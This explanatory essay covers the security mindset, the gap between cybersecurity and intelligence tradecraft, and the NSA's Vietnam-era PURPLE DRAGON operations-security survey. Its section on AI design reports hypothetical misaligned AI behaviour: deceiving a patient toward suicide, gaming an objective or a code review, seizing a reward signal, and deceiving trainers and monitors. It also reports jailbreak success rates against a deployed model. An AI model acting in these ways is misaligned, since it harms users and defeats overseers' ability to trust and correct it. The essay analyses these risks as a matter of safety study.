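# The security mindset in engineering: how intelligence work differs from conventional cybersecurity, and why the mindset is hard to teach

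## What is meant by a security mindset

A security mindset is the habit of looking for ways someone could deliberately make a system fail, and of doubting the assumptions its safety depends on. *The Security Mindset*, a short essay by the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier, did much to popularize the phrase. Wired News published it in March 2008, and later writers on the subject quote it at length.

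Schneier's essay opens with an ant farm that Uncle Milton Industries, a toy company, sold without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card that came in the box, and the company posted the ants there. A friend of Schneier's marvelled that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier thought instead that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody a customer named. The essay's other well-known example is SmartWater, a liquid containing a unique identifier tied to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Both products work as their makers intended, but they can be misused because they rely on an assumption that probably nobody wrote down, that customers will give their own address and owners will paint only their own things.

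Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make it fail. They do this compulsively, in shops and polling stations as much as at a keyboard. One of the essay's examples came from a student who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name, and who asked how a thief might use this. Schneier quibbled with her analysis over who would be liable and what the insurance would cover, but he put those points down to domain expertise and thought it mattered more that she had noticed the weakness.

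Schneier's much-repeated guess about teaching rests on that distinction. He wrote that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography, software security, safecracking or document forgery than to teach the mindset itself. He presented this as speculation and gave no data. It was also why he was so interested in a University of Washington course whose professor was trying to teach the mindset. The textbook chapter *Thinking About Security* similarly says that most people find it remarkably hard to think like a bad guy, but this is also a practitioner's impression and about equally weak as evidence.

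Readers of Schneier's blog objected within hours that good engineers think about failure all the time. Perhaps the most useful reply came from a test engineer with 17 years in an electronics plant, who said he was professionally paranoid about equipment breaking down by itself but gave little thought to people breaking it on purpose. Ross Anderson made the same distinction in *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of a standard textbook. Security engineers build systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance, and ordinary engineering skills cover only error and mischance. To deal with malice, they also need adversarial thinking, or reasoning about what an intelligent opponent wants, knows and can do, and how that opponent will respond to a defence.

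A flaw that would almost never cause trouble by accident can be easy to trigger on purpose. Suppose a program marks the start and end of an attached file with a long, random-looking string. The chance that the same string appears in the file by accident is almost zero, so a sensible programmer ignores it. But if the program builds the string from the machine's serial number, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows all three can predict the string and write a file that contains it.

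This example comes from a reader's comment under Ed Felten's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a reply to Schneier on a Princeton University blog. Felten, a computer scientist, added the idea of "harmless failures" to the definition. Misdirected ants do little harm, but the possibility irritates a person with the security mindset, who remembers it in case it matters later. Felten warned that a clever adversary can combine such failures into something dangerous. Companies that wanted no replies to their automatic emails, for instance, had used a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Somebody registered that domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, which included bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

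A security mindset also involves more than finding holes. *Security Mindset* (2022), a wiki entry by abramdemski on the web forum LessWrong, relays an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a designer can go on finding and patching flaws forever, so a secure system needs a positive argument for its security that rests on very few assumptions, each close to certain.

### What conventional cybersecurity protects

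Most people paid to think this way work in conventional cybersecurity, which protects computers, networks and data against unauthorised reading, alteration or disruption. The field has three main aims, which are officially defined in the US by the *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the government's standards agency. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction. Availability means that people entitled to the information can get it reliably and in time.

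In a hospital's patient database, confidentiality fails when a bored clerk reads a celebrity's file, and integrity fails when someone alters a recorded allergy. Availability failed in May 2017, when the WannaCry malware infected machines in several British hospitals. According to Anderson, the hospitals shut down their networks to limit the infection, then had to close their emergency departments too, because X-ray images now reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town.

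The main tool for the first two aims is access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may read or change what. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, a US government dictionary, defines access as the ability to make use of any resource of an information system. Anderson gives the example of a rule that lets nurses see the records of any patient their department has cared for in the previous 90 days. Enforcing even this simple-sounding rule requires software to track which department each nurse works in now and which departments have cared for each patient over those 90 days.

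Before writing such rules, a designer needs a threat model, a statement of what is to be protected, from whom, and what that opponent can do. NIST's entry *threat modeling* describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a "logical entity", such as a piece of data, an application or a whole system. The hospital's designer might name as opponents curious staff with valid passwords and criminals on the internet who want a ransom, and might assume that neither group can get into the server room. The design then would not have to protect against anyone who can. That may be a reasonable choice, since no hospital can afford to defend against everybody.

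Information can leak even when a protection works as designed. Hospitals often release records for research with the names removed. Anderson pointed out that a request for all males born in 1953 and treated for atrial fibrillation on 19 October 2003 should be enough to identify Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, whose trip to hospital that day was public knowledge. Similarly, a private detective who sees a man exchanging encrypted messages with a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases can guess what they are about without reading them.

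### What intelligence services do

Intelligence services make such inferences as part of their work. They also collect information that others want to keep to themselves, conceal their own activities, deceive rivals, recruit people with access to secrets, and guard against other services doing the same to them.

An intelligence service that wanted to know whether a foreign leader was gravely ill could break into the hospital's database. It could also pay a nurse who already has a password, befriend a radiologist's husband, count the cars outside the private wing, or find out which heart specialists had cancelled their holidays. The 90-day rule would stop hardly any of these methods, because the nurse's access is legitimate and counting cars doesn't require access to a database. If the leader's own service expected such attempts, it might send an empty motorcade to a different hospital.

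*Tradecraft* is the set of methods intelligence officers use for collecting, concealing, deceiving and checking. Examples include meeting a source without anyone noticing and testing whether the source is lying. *Counterintelligence* is work to detect, frustrate or exploit the efforts of hostile intelligence services. For example, an agency might exploit a known spy by leaving the spy in place and supplying false papers.

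*Operations security* (OPSEC) is a process for finding and controlling unclassified evidence from which an adversary could infer a secret. The cancelled holidays are evidence of this sort. The US military developed the process during the Vietnam War, and NIST's entry *operations security (OPSEC)* now describes it in five steps. *Operations security*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Citizendium, places it close to counterintelligence but with a narrower focus on protecting particular resources and how their owner intends to use them. Most of the relevant material is publicly available. The U.S. Army's page *Operations Security* says that nearly 90 percent of collected information comes from open sources, such as social media, newspapers and college theses, though this figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

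### One habit or two

People disagree about whether the security mindset in engineering has anything to do with intelligence work. In an online discussion of what an AI research project would need, one commenter said the mindset is wholly unrelated to espionage or government service. The commenter grouped it with the art of designing things that hold up under stress, with the added assumption that bad events do not happen only by chance.

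Anderson called "security" a terribly overloaded word. In an office, for example, the company may use it to mean that it can monitor everybody's email, while the staff may mean that it can't. Official definitions also differ. NIST defines information security in terms of the condition of information and information systems, and every item in its definition is defensive, whereas much of what an intelligence service does is attack. Intelligence officers also need qualities that finding a bug doesn't require, such as patience when recruiting a lonely clerk.

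The opposing view is that intelligence work and cybersecurity practise the same habit but draw the boundary of the system in different places. Schneier's essay leans this way, since it treats safecracking, document forgery and cryptography alike as domain expertise, secondary to the mindset. The Army's page describes OPSEC as a challenge to "look at ourselves through the eyes of an adversary", which is nearly the exercise Schneier recommended for practising the mindset. NIST lists OPSEC in its catalogue of security controls for information systems, so official guidance already mixes the two fields. Anderson warned engineers that enciphering an army's radio messages is often not enough, because an enemy who cannot read them may locate the transmitter and attack it. Felten's harmless failures closely resemble the scraps of information that OPSEC officers worry about.

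These parallels show that people in the two trades ask a similar question, but not that someone who is good at asking it in one trade will think to ask it in the other. A programmer may find flaws in code all day and never wonder why a colleague with gambling debts has started working late. If both trades rely on a single habit, the remedy is fairly simple, because widening the programmer's threat model to include colleagues, car parks and cancelled holidays should be enough. If they rely on two, a wider threat model won't change what the programmer notices, and an organisation that fears spies must find or train a different sort of person. Some security educators go further and doubt that even engineers share a single mindset. They would rather teach several attitudes, each suited to a different job in building a system.

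### Evidence, and the lack of a test

The evidence is uneven. Much of it is argument by practitioners such as Schneier and Felten. Case histories of espionage and military operations show what a defence missed, though historians tend to write up the cases that went badly. Interviews record how people describe their own thinking. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who all already identified strongly as having the mindset, so the study can't show how they differ from people who lack it. There are also some experiments and classroom trials, which could in principle show that a particular kind of training makes a difference, and observations of how AI companies behave.

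Schoenmakers and colleagues noted that the security mindset has no common definition, even though some employers say they want to hire for it. William Dutton, who studies the social side of the internet, used the phrase in an article carried by the Berlin research institute HIIG for the attitudes, beliefs and values that motivate ordinary users to keep protecting themselves and their networks. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), uses it for a healthy scepticism about what the agent is doing, and treats this as separate from technical knowledge. A careful user could have the mindset in both of these senses without ever considering how someone might misuse a system.

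There is also no accepted test for the security mindset. Psychologists have built many scales for related traits, and *MORPHEUS* (2025), a survey of human factors in cybersecurity, describes validated ones for risk-taking, risky online behaviour, intolerance of uncertainty and confidence in one's ability to protect information. None of these measures whether a person can find flaws.

The closest thing to a test of the security mindset is the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, a set of 25 multiple-choice questions. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes adversarial thinking as the core of cybersecurity. The inventory's developers polled 33 experts to settle on five skills: identifying vulnerabilities; identifying attacks; identifying security goals; identifying likely targets and attackers; and devising a defence. In *Psychometric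 Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, Poulsen, Herman and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 354 students at 29 colleges and universities, after excluding 220 attempts that were incomplete or took under 15 minutes. They concluded that the inventory is a valid and reliable measure of the conceptual knowledge students take from a first course. Herman, Huang and colleagues evaluated a harder sequel with 193 students in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment*.

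Conceptual knowledge is worth measuring, but it differs from the mindset Schneier described. One question in the inventory is about the most effective way to ensure that data flow in only one direction through a company network with three segments. Choosing well among the options, which include encryption, software firewalls and one-way physical connections, takes thought. But unlike the customer filling in the ant-farm card, a student taking a cybersecurity test already knows that there is something to protect and that somebody may want to get at it.

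## Arguments about what adversarial thinking consists of

Most accounts of adversarial thinking start from the claim that an opponent poses a different kind of problem from an accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) quantifies the difference in a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky. Amber doesn't see why security should be a separate subject, since programmers already have to stop their programs from crashing.

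### Why an opponent differs from an accident

Coral asks Amber to imagine a computer that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the machine do something its designer never intended, there are an enormous number of bad inputs, but they make up only one in every 10²³⁰⁰.

If the machine receives a billion random inputs a second, it will process 10²⁷ of them in 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the present age of the universe. The chance that even one of those is a bad input is about 10²⁷ × 10⁻²³⁰⁰, or 10⁻²²⁷³, so random testing would never reveal the problem.

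An opponent can choose inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose an input is bad whenever 958 of its 1,000 bytes follow a particular pattern. The other 42 bytes can hold anything, which allows about 10¹⁰¹ bad inputs, close to the number in Coral's example. An opponent who reads the program and works out the pattern can produce a bad input on the first attempt.

The buffer overflow, a well-known attack that Amber brings up later in the dialogue, works much like this. A programmer sets aside a fixed stretch of memory for some text and forgets to check how long the text is. An attacker sends a longer one, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, including the return address, which determines what the processor runs when the current routine finishes. If the attacker has designed the excess well, the processor jumps to code the attacker chose. Random text of the same length would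 probably just crash the program.

The calculation is a simplification, because real inputs aren't uniformly random. People type names and dates, so if an apostrophe in a surname triggers a flaw, a user called O'Brien will soon find it. An engineer commenting on Ed Felten's post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, wrote that chance is more devious than any human adversary, given a few billion events. This is a fair point about flaws that turn up once in a billion events, but an attacker may also find flaws that chance would turn up only once in 10²³⁰⁰.

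Amber concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but that what matters is the search, in which something selects for unusual states instead of reaching them by chance. A system with no bad states would be safe from an opponent of any intelligence, and a search can be dangerous even if nobody hostile is behind it. Yudkowsky relies on that last point when he applies the idea to AI.

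*AI safety mindset*, an article on the explanatory wiki Arbital, uses logic to contrast engineering with security. A bridge engineer needs to find some design *d* that stands up, or ∃*d*: Stands(*d*). A security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack *a* within the opponent's reach, or ∃*d* ∀*a*: Fails(*a*, *d*). A thousand failed attacks on a cipher are evidence, but not proof, that the next one will fail. The article offers this contrast as a metaphor, and it slightly understates the bridge engineer's task, because a bridge has to survive every storm. Storms still differ from attacks because engineers can estimate how strong storms get, and where the wind blows doesn't depend on which joint is weakest.

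### Ordinary paranoia and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking them. The harder one is finding the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them. For example, someone with the harder skill considers not only how an attacker might get at a file but also how to keep the system safe if one did.

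The dialogue's main example is a computer that checks passwords. In the simplest design, the computer keeps a file of usernames and passwords and compares what the user types with it. This is secure only if nobody else can read the file. An ordinary paranoid notices this and hides the file in a protected part of the disk. The design still relies on the file staying secret, and it now also depends on the new protective code, which may have more bugs than the rest because it runs less often. An intruder might also find a way to read the disk that bypasses this code.

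Amber next suggests encrypting the file. Someone who copies only the file now gets gibberish, so the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret. But the computer has to decrypt passwords to check them, so it must hold the key somewhere. The design now depends on nobody finding the key or tricking the computer into decrypting the passwords for them.

Amber thinks it must be better if the attacker has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven hiding places would be better still. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of finding each key. If those chances were independent, the intruder's chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But an intruder who has found one key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and might then have a 90 percent chance of finding each of the others. That would make the chance of finding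 all seven 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 5 percent, which is roughly half a million times higher. These percentages are made up, but any strong link between the thefts has a similar effect.

Coral's solution is to store only the result of putting each password through a one-way hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares it with the stored result. An intruder who reads the file can't log in with what it contains, and there is no key to steal or decryption routine to abuse. The design still depends on the hash function being hard to reverse and the passwords being hard to guess, since a thief can hash a few million common passwords and look for matches in the file.

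Salting helps protect against guessing. For each user, the computer generates a random string, called a salt, combines it with the password before hashing, and stores the salt next to the hash. Without salts, two users with the same password have the same hash, and a thief can hash a list of common passwords once, perhaps years in advance, and check it against every user. Salts force the thief to hash the list again for each user. But the thief can read the salts too, so they do little to protect a user with a very common password.

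Coral would still protect the file from readers, as a second line of defence in case someone has secretly broken the hash function. Coral also wants the remaining assumptions written down as plain facts that somebody can check, rather than as hopes like "nobody can guess a password". It would be better to assume that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning roughly that a guesser faces 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The chance of guessing a given password is then under one in a thousand.

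The figure of a trillion guesses also needs support. Coral assumes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and that the attacker keeps going for less than a month and has fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so these assumptions allow around 780 billion guesses.

Writing out the assumptions makes it easier to see where they stop applying. The limit of one guess a second holds at the login screen, but someone who has stolen the password file can guess on their own machine. At a billion guesses a second, they would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 13 days. A former security consultant who commented on the dialogue assumed that the site uses a deliberately slow function instead of a plain hash. Even then, he or she thought, any password below 45 bits is lost once a thief has the database, and anyone with less than 80 should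 feel uncomfortable.

The consultant also pointed out that on most websites the password still reaches the server at every login and sits briefly in its memory, where a bug can expose it. One fix is to hash the password on the user's computer. The server sends the salt and a number it will use only once. The user's computer hashes the password with the salt, hashes the result again with the number, and sends that back. The password never reaches the server. But the right reply can now be computed from what the server stores, so anyone who steals the file can log in as any user. Security again depends on the assumption that nobody will steal the file, which hashing had removed.

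The consultant's final design removes both. The user's computer turns the password into a pair of mathematically linked keys, and the server stores only the public one. At login, the user's computer proves that it has the private key without revealing it. A thief who has the file can still try to guess weak passwords, but can't log in with its contents alone. The consultant found it depressing that nobody was using a proper solution in 2017.

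Adding a part to a system can make it less secure. Arbital gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, whose designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the text more, but it also meant the machine never encrypted a letter as itself. A codebreaker who suspected that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the ciphertext and reject every position where a letter matched. With random text, that eliminates about 54 percent of the wrong positions (1 − (25/26)²⁰).

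Another commenter on the dialogue argued that redundancy can also work well. In Shamir's secret sharing, the owner of a key splits it into shares and gives them to different people, so that a thief has to compromise most or all of them. Seven shares kept in seven households are less likely to be stolen together than seven keys on one disk. The Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous browsing, similarly encourages the volunteers who run its network to use different operating systems, though the protection is limited because they all run the same Tor program.

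It is unclear whether ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill of removing assumptions are really two skills. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the division was his own, and his character Coral concedes that real-world categories are often fuzzy. His suspicion that many people can't learn the deeper skill rested on his own experience. A reader who had recently done well in a computer security class replied that paranoia probably comes in degrees. Exam scores in the class had one peak, whereas two might be expected if people either have the ability or lack it. This is also weak evidence, because total scores over many questions could have one peak even if one of the skills were all-or-nothing.

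The same reader gives more telling examples from work. After a major breach, one company hired expensive consultants to review its code, but then skipped one of the most basic steps that would have kept the same flaw from recurring. At another, an engineer put text on a web page with the standard print function instead of the safe one that everybody was supposed to use. Searching the code for the standard function would have caught the mistake. Both companies could have avoided these problems through sustained ordinary paranoia, without any deep new idea.

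### Why harmless failures matter

Felten's example of a "harmless failure" that turned out to matter is the donotreply.com case, in which companies sent email with a return address at that domain. They must have known they didn't control the domain, so they presumably thought any replies would disappear. But information could leak even if no customer replied. When a company's email went to an address that didn't exist, the mail system sent a notice to the return address, sometimes with a copy of the original message.

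Felten saw two ways to avoid this. The companies could have thought carefully about everything that might arrive at the address and realised that some of it was sensitive, or they could have stopped sending mail to somebody else's domain because it was bad hygiene. The second approach protects even people who would never have thought of bounced messages. One reader was surprised that so few people knew about RFC 2606, which reserves certain internet names, such as those ending in ".invalid", so that nobody can register them. A company that used one of those wouldn't have had to worry about who might buy the domain.

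Yudkowsky used the case as an example of the deeper skill he describes. An ordinary paranoid who hears that somebody might register the domain estimates how likely this is, and probably moves on to something more urgent. A person with the deeper skill is alarmed that they were wrong to think the emails go nowhere, because they no longer know what else might happen to the emails. Similarly, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even without a known exploit, because a crash shows that the code doesn't work the way they thought.

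Some harmless failures reveal information without causing any error. Another commenter on Felten's post described a computer that takes slightly longer to refuse access to a confidential file than to report that a file doesn't exist. Few programmers would see the delay as a fault, but an outsider can use it to find out which confidential files exist. An intelligence officer makes a similar inference from a heart specialist's cancelled holiday.

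Even misdirecting the ants resembles a less harmless trick. According to a third commenter, people angry with a notorious spammer signed him up for catalogues from hundreds of companies, and he was soon flooded with paper mail.

This is difficult to apply because complex systems misbehave in small ways all the time, and nobody can fix everything. Amber asks whether security professionals should worry mainly about people who choose "password" as their password, rather than about far-fetched attacks. Coral answers that they have to do both. That may well be true, but it offers little help to a team that has time for only one this month.

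### Engineers, lawyers and testers

The engineers who objected to Schneier's essay were right that they study failure. One of them, commenting on Felten's post, said he models failures as deliberate attacks even when there is no attacker, because that is the best way to guarantee a system's integrity. This comes close to conceding Schneier's point, since the commenter is imagining an adversary to do ordinary engineering. Most engineers stop once an accident is unlikely enough, and they are usually right to. Coral's kilobyte calculation shows why that rule fails when someone can choose the input.

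Another commenter thought the hard part was switching quickly between designing a system and designing attacks on it. On this view, hackers are often very good engineers who build attacks, but many know surprisingly little about securing a system because they are used to thinking of the other side as a fixed object and not as people who will respond.

Lawyers can also claim to have the security mindset. In a 2008 blog post, *The "Security Mindset" and "Thinking Like a Lawyer"*, a law professor complained that Schneier had compared security professionals only with other engineers. According to the professor, law students study one failure after another, which teaches them both to build things that won't fail in the same ways and to break things themselves. The professor had taught this for years and had no doubt that it could be taught. For example, a vague contract clause may cause no trouble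 between friends but still be worth millions to someone who later wants to get out of the deal. Auditors do something similar when they look beyond arithmetic errors and ask how a clerk could hide a theft.

A reader of the professor's post, who had worked on security products in the 1990s, said the only colleagues gifted at breaking into them worked in quality assurance, the department that tests products by trying to make them fail. Engineers from other teams mostly used techniques they already knew and rarely found anything the best testers had missed. The reader thought most hackers were like these engineers. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the ability isn't limited to people with "security" in their job title.

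Adversarial thinking may be limited to familiar areas. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue wrote that Israelis going through a security check at a shop often think about how they could have smuggled in a bomb, and joke about it with the people around them. The commenter attributed this to the many stories of such attacks in Israel, and saw it as a whole culture becoming more security-minded in one narrow field. The joke is partly mistaken, because guards search suspicious-looking people more thoroughly, so a harmless shopper who gets through easily hasn't shown that a bomber could. Someone who is good at spotting gaps in a bag search also may not notice that a website has failed to salt its passwords.

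Security educators who prefer to teach several attitudes rather than one mindset argue that there is little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like an attacker. They tie each attitude to a role, which also makes students easier to assess. A teacher can more easily check whether a designer has listed the assumptions behind a design, or whether a tester keeps going after the obvious attacks have failed, than whether a student sees the world as a burglar would.

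The reader who thought paranoia came in degrees had reached a similar view, and said security work requires three moods that people don't usually combine: paranoia, playful pleasure in breaking other people's assumptions, and mindful diligence. They gave the example of Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used encryption software. They suspected that a competent programmer, shown the code and told it contained a vulnerability, could have found it in time, and that the bug survived because nobody had read that section diligently.

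The case for several attitudes has a gap too, because thin evidence for one mindset isn't evidence for several. Dividing the work by role could also leave flaws that no team catches, such as a password file left unhashed because each team assumed another was hashing it.

### Whether the mindset applies to the design of AI

Some AI researchers want to apply adversarial thinking to the design of AI systems, which is separate from protecting an AI company against spies. *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a short post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that people who write about AI safety tend to ask how a solution will work rather than how it will fail.

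The post's example is an AI that can't act, but only gives written answers that it predicts will achieve the user's goal. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might falsely answer that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then take their own life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. MIRI added that infinite scepticism made no sense, and that researchers have to think in probabilities.

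Arbital makes a fuller case, which applies even if everything goes well and the AI isn't an adversary. An AI that maximises some measure is in effect searching through everything that could raise it, so a designer who expects a particular result is claiming that nothing else would score higher. This is a claim about every alternative, much like the claim that no attack on a cipher will succeed.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI with the goal of improving the compression of its sensory data would do science and create art, because both can reveal patterns that make data easier to compress. Arbital's article points out that the AI could score much better by building a device that encrypts a long stream of zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random and incompressible until the AI got the key, and then it could describe the whole stream in a few words.

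Yudkowsky drew practical advice from the same comparison. He had once suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such a rapid gain unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess whether it would happen. The system should suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. It should also need an operator's permission to use a new capability, so that nobody has to press a stop button in time. Developers then don't have to assume that someone will react quickly enough, just as hashing means they don't have to assume that nobody can read the password file. The design still depends on the measurement and the suspension working.

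Other researchers think that computer security is the wrong model for machine learning. Security systems are so fragile that adding a salt after hashing a password, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless. Neural networks tolerate much larger changes. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers in some models with little loss of performance. They can also add together the weight changes from training on two different tasks to get a model that does both. Larger models often learn faster and are more robust, whereas larger security systems usually have more vulnerabilities.

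These sceptics' more important argument is that training has no opponent. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99 percent of the time won't get worse with use, because the training algorithm isn't an adversary. When people try to make chatbots break their rules, the adversary is the user. The sceptics also don't think a good AI must withstand every possible input. Torture can make decent people act against their values, but it matters more that they try to avoid being tortured.

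In recent tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A published jailbreak, or method of getting around safeguards, written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. These results are a strong reason to think adversarially about AI systems that the public can use, but the sceptics already accept that. The results don't settle whether designers need the same mindset when they train a model to have good values.

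Defenders of the comparison mostly agree that the training algorithm isn't malicious, but they worry about the system it produces. Designers choose the objective and the training data, and if those choices lead to an AI with bad aims, it will be late to start thinking about an opponent. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) argues that training also involves something like a contest. The trainers aim to produce a system that learns better than people do. If one of their safety assumptions is false, the system may discover this or something that follows from it. The trainers want it to behave as if the assumption were true, but training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts.

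Suppose a company rewards an AI for code that passes human review, assuming that the reviewers catch faulty code. If they often miss it, training will favour code that looks right whether or not it is, and a more capable AI will be better at producing such code. The danger comes from the kind of search that Coral described and doesn't require anyone to be hostile. But the argument applies only where an assumption is false, and it doesn't establish how often that happens or how often the result would be dangerous rather than just a nuisance.

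The two camps also agree on more than their arguments suggest. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) summarises Yudkowsky's position as the view that people shouldn't build powerful AIs that work against them in the first place. The sceptics want to avoid creating hostile intelligences too, but they think this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Some critics say that computer security gives people credit for a flaw only when they can demonstrate it, whereas people who predict AI disasters get credit for imagining one. They also suspect that people remember warnings that come true and forget false alarms, so the habit of looking for failures can make failure seem more likely than it is. Arbital similarly advises that anyone who claims to be an expert in AI safety should have a record of finding flaws, preferably in areas where others can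 check that the flaw is real. One of its main examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Nick Hay, a student of AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, noticed that such an agent could earn more reward by seizing control of the signal than by doing what its programmers wanted. Others can check this reasoning, but nobody can build AIXI because it isn't computable.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) makes a related complaint, that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, relies on analogies when a book with that title ought to be full of evidence. The three run an AI company and have been told that their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. Still, the complaint has some force against the arguments from security. Enigma and the password file come from fields where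 everybody knows there is an opponent, so they can show what to do about one, but not that training an AI will create one.

Some technical plans for AI safety are designed to cover both possibilities, by training the model to have the right aims and adding monitoring and access control to limit the damage if the training fails. This resembles Coral's advice to hash the passwords and protect the file anyway. As with the seven keys, much depends on whether the defences would fail together, since a model that had learned to deceive its trainers might be able to deceive its monitors too.

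## How operations security was worked out in the Vietnam War

Operations security began with an investigation into why the enemy often seemed to know that American air raids in Vietnam were coming. *Purple Dragon* (1993) is the National Security Agency's in-house history of that investigation. The agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, originally classified the history as top secret. Censors blacked out long passages and the author's name before its release.

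### Raids that the enemy expected

The problem affected three air operations. ROLLING THUNDER, which began in February 1965, sent fighter-bombers against targets in North Vietnam. ARC LIGHT, which began that June, sent B-52 bombers from Guam, and later from other bases, against communist forces in South Vietnam. BLUE SPRINGS used drones to take photographs over North Vietnam and China.

By the summer of 1966, the bombing was clearly achieving less than commanders had expected. Searches of areas that B-52s had hit found fewer casualties and less wrecked equipment than planners had predicted, and North Vietnam kept sending men and supplies south. Either American intelligence was wrong about where the enemy was, or the enemy was leaving before the bombs fell.

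NSA already had evidence that the enemy was getting warnings. Chinese forces in North Vietnam were sending short, formulaic messages in Morse code. Following a hunch by Leigh Sawyer, who ran one of the agency's branches, Sawyer's analysts compared the messages with American operations and found a near perfect match with raids planned over the northeast of the country. When the US stopped bombing between 24 December 1965 and 31 January 1966, the messages stopped too. The analysts eventually linked them to 80 to 90 percent of all ROLLING THUNDER missions.

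The messages stopped during the bombing pause, which is strong evidence that they were about the bombing, because messages about something else would probably have continued. But this didn't show how the Chinese knew. After Sawyer briefed General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Wheeler slammed his fist on the desk and shouted, "Goddam it, we've been penetrated!"

Penetration would have meant a spy or a broken cipher. The officials who set up the investigation thought neither could explain everything. They assumed the enemy probably wasn't reading the most secure American ciphers and couldn't have enough spies in South Vietnam to learn of every operation in advance. That left the possibility that American forces were giving the information away themselves.

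### The survey

The Joint Chiefs authorised a survey, under the cover name PURPLE DRAGON, to test this idea. The survey began in December 1966. The military already had specialists who listened to its own radio traffic for mistakes, but they couldn't monitor everything, and they discovered a lapse only after it had happened. They were also unlikely to find a leak that didn't involve a radio.

The survey teams had no clear guidance at first and improvised. They put themselves in the enemy's position and followed each operation step by step, from the first plans until after the aircraft had returned. They began by reading the orders, directives and radio instructions to learn how each mission was supposed to work. They paid at least as much attention to small details as to the main events, because the enemy might learn just as much from them.

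An ordinary inspection checks whether people are following the rules. The PURPLE DRAGON teams also wanted to know what an outsider could learn when everybody followed the rules. This resembles Schneier's habit of asking how a product could go wrong while working as its makers intended.

The investigation doesn't settle whether engineers and intelligence officers share one security mindset. NSA supported the investigation with code specialists, linguists and people who analysed patterns in radio traffic, among others. Because the method worked with a mixture of people, the case can't show whether a good codebreaker working alone would have thought to look at a flight's paperwork.

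### Flight plans, drones and radar

Some of the most revealing information about the B-52s came from civil aviation rules. International agreements required a flight plan whenever an aircraft was due to pass from one air traffic control centre to another. The new centre also had to know when and where the aircraft would arrive, and was asked to reserve an altitude for it. That centre then published a Notice to Airmen and broadcast it to all the neighbouring centres. The notice gave the aircraft's altitude and route, and when and where it would enter and leave the zone.

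The notices existed to prevent collisions, so they had to reach people outside the US military. Anyone who read them could learn that a group of large aircraft would soon be crossing the South China Sea, without breaking a cipher or bribing a clerk. Better access control on military computers would have made no difference, because the Air Force was deliberately sharing the information.

NSA measured the effect of the survey's recommendations by listening to two North Vietnamese stations that broadcast alerts. In December 1966, the stations gave alerts for 34 percent of B-52 strikes, with an average warning of eight and a half hours. By April 1967, they gave alerts for only 5 percent, with an average warning of less than 30 minutes. With eight hours' warning, a unit could pack up its camp and walk away, but with half an hour it might have time only to take shelter.

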